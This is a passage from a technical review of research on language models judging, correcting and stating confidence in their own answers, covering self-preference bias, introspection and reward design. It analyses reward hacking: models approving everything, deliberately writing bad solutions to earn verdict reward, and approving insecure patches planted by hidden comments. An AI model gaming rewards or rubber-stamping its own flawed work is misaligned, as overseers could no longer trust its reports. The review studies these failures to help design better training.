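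Tsui ran a smaller test of this kind with Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The user's turn contained errors that the model had made and left uncorrected. The models corrected few of them. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2-7B corrected 6.1% of 198 errors, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 6.4% of 172 and Llama corrected 9.9% of 274. On another benchmark, Llama corrected 10.8% of 130 factual errors and 4.3% of 138 mathematical ones.

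The rates are probably so much lower because a model's own errors come from questions it finds hard. Suppose a model can solve 90 out of 100 problems, and would catch any error in those 90 but none in the other ten. If a researcher inserts an error into each of the 100 solutions, the model catches 90% of them. Its own errors are all in the other ten, so it catches none of them. Difficulty accounts for some of the gap in Tsui's results too, but even without the two hardest sources of problems, Qwen2.5-7B corrected only 12.5% of its own mathematical errors, compared with 89.5% of the errors inserted into school mathematics solutions.

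Even the low figures may overstate the effect of moving an answer to the user's turn. The test includes only answers that the model got wrong and didn't correct, so the correction rate in its own turn is zero by definition, and any second attempt would probably fix a few. Isolating the effect would require a comparison with second attempts that leave the answer in the model's turn. On these results, moving 100 of a small model's errors to the user's turn would correct between 4 and 11 of them. The 64.5% is a poor guide to how many real errors a change of label would reveal.

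### Judging code in a new conversation

A model might still judge its own work more fairly in a new conversation, even if it couldn't correct the errors. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The model gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in a follow-up turn, or in a new conversation with the patch in the user's turn. Unlike in Tsui's main test, the models had written the text themselves and were always asked to judge it.

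The researchers used software tests to establish which patches worked, then measured how well the judge's ratings separated good patches from faulty ones. When the judge rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up turn and 0.89 in the same response. It fell because ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of good ones. When the judge rated another model's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if they appeared in the judge's own turn. The effect therefore seems to occur only when the patch is the model's own and appears in its own turn. A developer who tested this kind of self-check only on other models' code would miss the problem.

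The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging software patches, given that Iyengar found 0.75 within tasks on a similar benchmark. The paper is also inconsistent about which model gave the ratings. The text attributes them to Claude Sonnet 4, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

The effect also appeared when models judged security. The researchers led models to write insecure patches by hiding comments in the code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the patch was its own. Letting the model reason for longer didn't consistently help.

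Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference. In a new conversation, ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. This suggests that developers should move the answer into a new conversation, and that also attributing it to someone else would add little.

Labels can matter more in other tasks. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no right answers. The judges didn't favour their own selections when there were no labels, but with labels they gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them. Labels may have more influence on such a task than on judging patches, because a patch either works or doesn't.

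### Recognising and favouring one's own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models recognise their own writing without any label. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from those of the other two models.

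The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own text more than 90% of the time, and models that were better at recognition showed a stronger preference. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that recognition causes the preference, though they note that the correlation doesn't prove it. They also attached false labels to the summaries. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, but Llama 2 didn't. On the other dataset, no model clearly did.

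A preference for familiar text could produce similar results without the judge recognising its own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that link biased judgements to how probable or familiar the judge finds the text. A good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by using three other models to establish which response is better. Even then, a judge may pick its own answer over a better one because the question is too hard for it.

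Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured the probability that the judge voted for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference, and measured the probability that the judge voted for that one. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as favouritism.

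On MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B gave its own losing answers an average probability of 46.8%, only 7.3 points more than it gave other models' losing answers. Most of the apparent self-preference was therefore poor judgement of hard questions. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own losing summaries less than other models' losing summaries.

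Some favouritism remained, mostly in larger models. For Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, 23.3 of 65.4 points remained. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that models judge their own errors more leniently than comparable errors from other sources, but a model could produce either result without recognising its own text. It may accept its own wrong answer more readily because it would judge that answer correct whatever its source.

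### Noticing words it didn't choose

A model may have evidence of authorship besides style, because its earlier hidden states can indicate what it was about to say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with Anthropic's Claude models. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter replaced its response with a random word such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

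Lindsey then added a pattern associated with bread to the model's hidden states as it processed the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. The model now more often answered that "bread" was intended, and sometimes gave a made-up reason. Adding the pattern after the inserted word had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier states, not just on whether the word suited the sentence.

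The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey describes the introspective abilities in these experiments as highly unreliable, but the results are still a reason to doubt that text inserted into a model's turn is a perfect substitute for text the model wrote. They might also help explain why Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias with a model's own patches.

Checking whether it had planned an answer wouldn't help a model find its own false answers. If it had selected James Monroe as the third president before writing the name, its earlier internal states would confirm that it had planned to write "James Monroe", even though the third president was Thomas Jefferson.

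## Training models to judge their own solutions

A model that accepts too many of its own wrong answers may learn to judge its answers better if training rewards it for correct verdicts. The model first writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer. Software compares each final answer with the known one and labels the solution right or wrong. The model then sees the problem and one of its solutions, without the label, and writes a check that ends in a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict agrees with the label and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded checks more probable, and the process repeats with new solutions from the updated model.

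In the gift-bag problem, GPT-3.5 answered 18 dollars when the right answer was 24. If a model checked that solution eight times and wrote "incorrect" three times, each of those three checks would receive a reward of 1. Training would then make those three more probable and the other five less probable.

### Rewards a model can earn without judging

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 95% of the solutions are right. Always writing "correct" then gets an average reward of 0.95. Recognising 90% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones gets only 0.895, so training would push the model towards approving everything. Once it does, all its verdicts on a given solution get the same reward, and an algorithm that learns by comparing those rewards gets no training signal.

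Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* that a plain reward of 0 or 1 was ineffective because right solutions soon dominated the training data. A model can then earn reward by calling every solution correct. Early in training, or on very hard problems, it can instead earn reward by calling everything incorrect.

The simplest remedy is to train on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A judge that always gives the same verdict then scores 0.50, while the better judge scores 0.85. Chen and colleagues balance each batch this way. They sample eight solutions to each of 128 problems, then keep 128 of the 1,024 from a wide range of problems, half right and half wrong. They also filter out solutions that are malformed, too long or without a single final answer, and problems on which every solution is wrong.

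Even when a batch is balanced, the model can judge the problem instead of the solution. The model from the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 10% on hard ones, could write "correct" for every solution to an easy problem and "incorrect" for every solution to a hard one. Its verdicts would be right 90% of the time, but they wouldn't help it choose between two solutions to the same problem.

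Zhang and colleagues use a reward that in principle closes this shortcut. If $G_c$ of the $G$ solutions to a problem are right and $G_i$ are wrong, a verdict earns

$$\hat r_v = \begin{cases} 2G_i/G & \text{for accepting a right solution} \\ 2G_c/G & \text{for rejecting a wrong one} \\ 0 & \text{for a wrong verdict} \end{cases}$$

When six of eight solutions are right, accepting a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. Over the eight solutions, always accepting or always rejecting earns a total of 3, and perfect judgement earns 6.

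The training algorithm probably undoes much of this weighting, though. Like R1-Zero's, it divides each reward by the spread of rewards within a group, which here is the set of verdicts on one solution. All the right verdicts on a solution get the same reward, so the result is the same whether that reward is 0.5 or 1.5. Based on the published formulas, the main remaining effect is that problems whose solutions are all right or all wrong drop out, because no verdict on them is rewarded. The weighted reward still made the 7B model's verdicts clearly more accurate than the plain reward did, but it helped the 1.5B model less.

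A single reward for both the solution and the verdict can also teach a model to give up on hard problems. Suppose each is worth half a point, and a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and an 80% chance of judging its attempt correctly. A real attempt earns 0.45 on average. An obviously bad solution that the model correctly calls incorrect earns 0.50, so training favours deliberately bad solutions over real attempts. Making the solution and the verdict separate training examples with separate rewards removes this incentive, because the solution then earns nothing for being easy to judge.

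### Training only to judge

Chen and colleagues trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 chat models, one only to solve mathematics problems and the other only to judge its own solutions. Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps. For the 1.5B model, they tracked both skills throughout. Training that model to judge its own solutions improved both skills, but training it to solve problems did not improve its judging.

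They also had the models judge solutions that another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had written for the benchmark problems. The table gives the share of verdicts that were right:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

These figures show that the skill carries over to judging another model's solutions, but they don't measure how well the models judge their own. They also support the claimed asymmetry less well for larger models, since the 7B model gained 4.4 points from learning to solve and 5.0 from learning to judge. Because the figures are plain accuracies, part of the 1.5B model's large gain could come from its share of "correct" verdicts moving closer to the actual share of correct solutions in the test.

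On six sets of mathematics problems, the models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and their solutions were much shorter:

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

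The larger models did better on two of the six test sets when trained to solve problems than when trained to judge solutions. On AMC 2023, the difference was 4.2 points for the 3B model and 5.6 points for the 7B model. On AIME 2025, the 7B model solved 18.1% of the problems when trained to solve and 11.7% when trained to judge.

The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training added. The 1.5B model's majority-voting results include the untrained model, and the gains are small. With 32 votes, accuracy on MATH-500 was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after learning to solve problems and 55.2% after learning to judge solutions. If learning to solve adds only two points, it is less impressive that learning to judge matches it.

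Chen and colleagues think the solutions are shorter because the model checks its work only when it has reason to. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered significantly more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. That supports part of their explanation, but the difference in length may also have a simpler cause. Training to solve can reward long solutions if they succeed more often, while training to judge never rewards solutions.

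One possible reason that practice at judging improves solving is that judging includes solving. According to *S2R* (2025), which describes an earlier method for training self-verification and self-correction, existing models tend to verify an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. If Chen and colleagues' models did this too, the reward for a correct verdict would often reinforce reasoning that reached the right answer. *S2R* also uses checks that confirm an answer without solving the problem again, and training on those alone would help show whether practice at judging still improves solving.

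### Training both skills together

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) train models to solve problems and judge their own solutions together, using a method they call RISE. In each training step, a Qwen2.5 base model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems and receives another 128 prompts to judge solutions it has just written. A right answer in the required format scores 1, a wrong answer in that format −0.5, and an answer in any other format −1. When judging, the model predicts which of these scores its solution received, and its prediction is scored on the same scale. The baseline is the same training without the judging task.

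RISE improved problem-solving only slightly. Average accuracy across five problem sets rose from 24.0% to 24.4% for the 1.5B model, from 32.5% to 33.5% for the 3B model and from 41.7% to 42.9% for the 7B model. The models' accuracy in judging their own solutions rose far more, from 26.8% to 74.5%, from 35.8% to 74.3% and from 46.6% to 69.2%, respectively.

The larger gains need a comparison with fixed verdicts. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model solved 2.9% of the problems and 85.0% of its verdicts were right, but calling every solution incorrect would have been right about 97% of the time. The next table does the same for the 7B model. Its last column gives the accuracy of whichever fixed verdict suits each problem set better, assuming that every answer was in the required format:

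| Problem set | Baseline, solved | Baseline, right verdicts | RISE, solved | RISE, right verdicts | RISE, best fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.5% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 83.8% | 74.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.1% | 21.7% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.3% | 56.5% | 55.9% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Minerva Math | 34.2% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 48.6% | 65.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 41.6% | 36.7% | 65.9% | 63.3% |

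The baseline's verdicts were right slightly more often than its solutions, as one would expect from a model that approves nearly everything. RISE corrected much of this bias toward approval. It is less clear whether it also taught the model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Its verdicts were clearly more accurate than a fixed verdict on MATH-500 and AMC, but on average the two were almost equal (69.2% and 69.4%). A model that had learned only to recognise hard problems could also do well on this measure.

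Testing whether the verdicts help to choose an answer is more informative. With four attempts per problem, weighting each vote by the model's own judgement raised accuracy over a plain vote by 1.9 points for the 7B model and 0.2 points for the 3B model. With eight attempts and the same weighting, the RISE 7B model reached 49.8%, compared with 48.3% for the baseline.

Liu and colleagues also give an example of better checking within a solution. The problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The baseline answered 222 and checked that it was divisible by 2 and by 3, but not by 5. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked that it ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. In the conference version, they also report gains for newer Qwen3 models.

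A model learning to judge its own solutions needs to train on solutions it wrote recently. When Liu and colleagues instead trained a model to judge solutions written by the fully trained baseline, it solved problems as well as after normal RISE training but judged its own solutions much less accurately. Zhang and colleagues address this by keeping only the solutions from the last 60 training steps.

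Averaged over five sets of problems, a 7B mathematics model reached 43.8% accuracy when its training included verdicts on its own solutions, compared with 43.0% after the same training without verdicts. For a 1.5B reasoning model, the figures were 56.6% and 52.9%. On MATH-500, 87.2% of the 7B model's verdicts on its own solutions were right after training, up from 73.2% before. The model solved 83.6% of these problems, so always writing "correct" would have been right about that often.

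The paper doesn't give the false positive rate, but the accuracy and F1 score (92.8) allow an estimate. If 83.6% of the solutions were right, the trained model accepted about 99% of the right ones and 74% of the wrong ones. 87.3% of the accepted solutions would then be right, a verifier gain of 3.7 points. By the same calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted about 59% of the same wrong solutions.

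To choose among 16 solutions, Zhang and colleagues have each one contribute $1 + \alpha s$ votes to its answer, where $s$ is the probability that the model puts on "Yes" after checking the solution:

| Problem set | 7B, plain vote | 7B, weighted vote | 1.5B, plain vote | 1.5B, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.0% | 87.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.7% | 26.7% | 52.0% | 57.7% |
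| AIME 2025 | 21.7% | 19.0% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.3% | 73.3% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.1% | 39.7% | 47.6% | 51.0% |

The weighted vote won in nine of ten cases. Checking a solution took the 7B model 24% as many tokens as writing one, and the 1.5B model 35%. Picking the solution that a separate 8B verifier scored highest did worse than a plain vote in every case. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the verifier's training on solutions unlike those of the newly trained models. Its scores did correlate less with correctness on their 7B model's solutions (0.375) than on those of two ordinary chat models (0.449 and 0.423).

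The 1.5B model gained more, but its verdicts carried very little weight. Its $\alpha$ was 0.1, so each solution counted for between 1 and 1.1 votes. With 16 solutions, that is never enough to overturn a lead of even one vote, so the verdicts could only break ties. They were useful for choosing between equally popular answers, but giving them more weight removed the benefit. When $\alpha$ was 1, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 91.0%, the same as for a plain vote.

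Training on both tasks in every step may not be the best way to combine them. Chen and colleagues compared it with training on verdicts for 400 steps before 600 steps on solutions, and with alternating between the tasks:

| Model | Solutions only | Both in every step | Verdicts, then solutions | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
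| 7B | 38.9% | 37.2% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

Alternating did best at all three model sizes, though at 3B it tied with training only on verdicts, at 29.5%. It beat training on solutions alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points but needs extra computation.

### Proofs without an answer to compare

These methods rely on software that compares a final answer with a known one. A proof has no final answer to compare, and in other problems a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues replaced the comparison with a trained verifier.

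They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier learned to describe what was wrong with a proof and predict its grade. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted grade and $s$ is the mathematicians' grade.

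That reward doesn't depend on whether the criticisms are true. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right grade of 0 and justify it with a flaw that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of its criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing how accurately it predicted the proofs' grades. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so some of it may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier grades highly, even if they aren't more accurate.

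The proof generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment, which depends on both the predicted grade and the quality of the criticisms. If the criticisms are sound, the rewards are:

| Proof | Grade the generator gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
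| Minor errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always earns more reward than hiding it, and repairing it earns more still. The weights also reduce the incentive to give up, compared with equal shares. In the earlier example, where the model solved 10% of problems and judged 80% of its attempts correctly, an attempt now earns 0.27, compared with 0.24 for an honest failure. Giving up still earns more when the chance of success is 5%, because an attempt then earns only 0.23. Shao and colleagues don't report that their model learned to give up.

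The reward also favours the verdict more likely to be right over an accurate statement of doubt. A generator that assigns its proof a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed earns the most reward on average by giving itself a 1. Training it to report the 60% would require a reward for calibrated probabilities instead.

Given a large amount of computation to write and check proofs repeatedly, the final generator fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own judgment. For every problem it fully solved, one of its proofs passed all 64 of its own checks. On the others, it typically identified real faults in its proofs.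 This is strong evidence that such a model can judge its own proofs, although the contests had few problems and the paper gives no false positive rate for the generator's verdicts.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, the proofs that the generator graded best scored significantly higher than its average proof. But the trained verifier assigned those scores, and the generator had started from the verifier's weights and learned to match its scores.

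### New subjects, trusted labels and drift

A trained self-check is most useful for problems without a known answer, since software can check the others directly, but the tests described here hardly cover such problems. Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all trained and tested on mathematics, and their main experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues say that programming and agent tasks remain untested. DeepSeekMath-V2 covers a harder kind of mathematics but no other subject.

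Even within mathematics, the RISE results show larger models judging their own solutions less accurately on Minerva Math, which draws on university science courses and differs most from the training problems. There, 66.0% of the 1.5B model's verdicts were right, compared with 56.1% of the 3B model's and 48.6% of the 7B model's, although the larger models solved more of the problems. A tendency to judge solutions to hard problems incorrect would produce this pattern, because that verdict is wrong more often as a model solves more of them.

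The source of the labels also affects what a model learns. Rewarding a model for agreeing with a checker teaches it to predict the checker's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If checking software rejects a right answer because of its format, the model learns to reject it too. If the software checks only the final answer, the model's verdict of "correct" means that the answer probably matches the reference answer, even if the reasoning is unsound. In law or medicine, experts would have to supply the labels and may disagree, so the model would also learn which expert opinion the labels follow.

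When the labels come from outside, the judge's errors don't change which solutions count as right. That protection weakens when a trained verifier labels the solutions. Suppose that of 100 proofs, 50 are sound, 40 have a flaw that the verifier catches 90% of the time, and ten have a flaw that it never catches. The verifier accepts the 50 sound proofs, four with the first flaw and all ten with the second, for a total of 64. Now suppose that training the generator against this verifier removes the first flaw, but only 20 of those 40 proofs become sound and the other 20 acquire the second flaw. The verifier then accepts all 100 proofs, of which 70 are sound. Its acceptance rate has risen by 36 points but the share of sound proofs by only 20, and the share of accepted proofs that are sound has fallen from 78% to 70%.

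Retraining the verifier can then make the error permanent. In the automatic labelling that DeepSeek used for its last two rounds, a proof gets a grade of 1, meaning complete, if repeated checks find no confirmed fault. Extra checks only help to find flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If it never notices a proof's flaw, the proof can be labelled complete, and the next verifier learns from that label. Shao and colleagues say that their automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures.

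Regular grading by experts would detect this drift, provided they grade a random sample of proofs and not only those the verifier marks as doubtful. A formal proof checker such as Lean could also detect some of it. In 2026, researchers were still developing verifiers for proofs in ordinary language, including *ProofVerifier* (2026) and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), and *LeanPRM* (2026) proposes to ground their training in Lean. Lean's verdict on a formal proof doesn't change as the generator and the verifier adapt to each other, but a person or model must still translate the proof into Lean without changing what it claims.

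## Training models to state calibrated confidence

To teach a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, training has to base the reward on the probability it states, not just on whether its verdict is right.

Rewarding a model only for correctness doesn't train it to state calibrated confidence. If a model names Thomas Jefferson as the third president, it gets a reward of 1 whether it adds "60%" or "100%", so training doesn't push the stated confidence in either direction. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone, using questions from HotpotQA, and then asked it for its confidence. It got 63.0% of the questions right, but its calibration error (ECE) and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores it would have got by stating 100% every time.

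### A reward that depends on the number

Damani and colleagues propose RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If the model states a confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. When the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

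Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, so the penalty is smallest at $q = p$. Subtracting it from the expected reward for correctness, which is $p$, gives

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

A model that states its confidence accurately earns an average reward of $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance that its answer is correct, so it earns the most by giving its most likely answer. If Jefferson has a 60% chance of being right and Monroe has a 30% chance, answering "Jefferson, 60%" earns 0.36 on average and "Monroe, 30%" earns 0.09. Overstating the confidence by answering "Jefferson, 100%" reduces the average reward from 0.36 to 0.20.

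The reward for correctness is needed so that the model doesn't gain by giving answers that are clearly wrong. With the penalty alone, "Jefferson, 60%" would score −0.24 on average, which is worse than the 0 for "Napoleon, 0%". Damani and colleagues point out that two earlier methods have this flaw because they rewarded only calibration.

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't close the loophole for every scoring rule. The logarithmic score also has its best expected value at $q = p$, but its penalty has no upper limit. Suppose a right answer scores $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. "Jefferson, 60%" scores −0.07 on average, while "Napoleon, 0%" scores 0. An honest attempt does better than a surely wrong answer only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger reward for correctness narrows the range of $p$ where the surely wrong answer scores better but can't eliminate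 it, because the expected penalty rises infinitely steeply from $p = 0$, while the expected reward rises only in proportion to $p$.

### Fine-tuning on graded answers

An older approach trains only the model's confidence, without changing its answers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters answer about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets. They graded the answers, then fine-tuned a small set of added weights to predict whether each answer was correct, "yes" or "no". The confidence is the probability of "yes", so this is a trained version of P(True) rather than a number the model writes out.

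Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat prompting and sampling on free-text versions of the MMLU exam questions, and the benefit of more data shrank after about 5,000. Penalizing the model for drifting from the original model's predictions cut the ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but barely raised the AUROC, from 0.702 to 0.716. The confidence estimates worked about as well on social science, which the training data hardly covered, and they carried over between multiple-choice and free-text questions.

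Kapoor and colleagues used separate weights for answering and for confidence. They would prefer a single model for both, but note that the correctness labels would then keep changing during training. RLCR handles this by grading new answers at every step.

### What the reward achieves

For RLCR, Damani and colleagues had the model reason, answer, write an analysis of its uncertainty and then state a confidence. The 20,000 training questions each came with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions had both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third had one and a third had neither. The researchers also tested the models on six other sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions:

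| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained on correctness, answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Trained on correctness, separate 7B classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
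| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, almost the same as with correctness training. On the other datasets it had the best calibration and ranking, but its ECE of 0.21 was still large.

RLCR did less well in mathematics, where its AUROC after training on 15,000 problems was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate classifier. Fine-tuning the model first on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78. But the fine-tuned model's accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without this fine-tuning and 47.8% for the untrained model.

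The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward as RLCR, $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. On factual questions, training with this reward cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and slightly raised accuracy, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper also compares this training with two supervised fine-tuning methods on five sets of factual questions. The supervised methods reduced overconfidence but lowered accuracy from 24.5% to between 21.1% and 22.4%, with an ECE of at least 0.204. Training with the reward raised accuracy to 27.4%,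 with an ECE of 0.036.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it, so using the marker raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is below 57%. After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain is probably due to formatting, because the share of responses that included the required answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

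### Confidence before and after the answer

In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues have the model state its confidence once before it reasons and again after it answers. They train the first confidence to match the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the second to match whether the answer it gave is right.

When a model states its confidence before writing anything, the choice of training target affects noise more than the optimum. The expected Brier penalty is smallest at the model's success rate whether the target is a single outcome or an average over several attempts, but a single outcome is a noisier estimate of that rate. When the model states its confidence after answering, the choice changes what it learns. If right and wrong answers to the same question have the same target, training doesn't reward the model for telling them apart.

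Finlay and colleagues trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers (BigMathDigits) and compared CALIBER with their own implementation of RLCR. Each cell gives the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer, followed by its AUROC:

| Test | 7B, RLCR | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, RLCR | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
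| GPQA | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

CALIBER was better calibrated in all eight cases, but its ranking was better in only five. The small differences on BigMathDigits mean little, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. The other three sets don't have this problem, and on them, swapping the two targets made the ECE worse for both model sizes. This supports matching each target to what the model has seen.

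### Numbers the model never writes

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence scores that the model writes, and small reasoning models rarely write low ones. Wang and colleagues show that the training signal for each score is proportional to how often the model already writes it. If a model writes "30%" after one answer in a thousand, training hardly increases how often it does so, even for answers where 30% would be accurate.

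Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the question's success rate and that response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. They balance the data so that every target value is equally common. The model learns to state confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

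They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, most of them factual:

| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
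| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but made the ranking worse. CalibSFT followed by reinforcement learning improved both measures, as did four other reinforcement learning methods.

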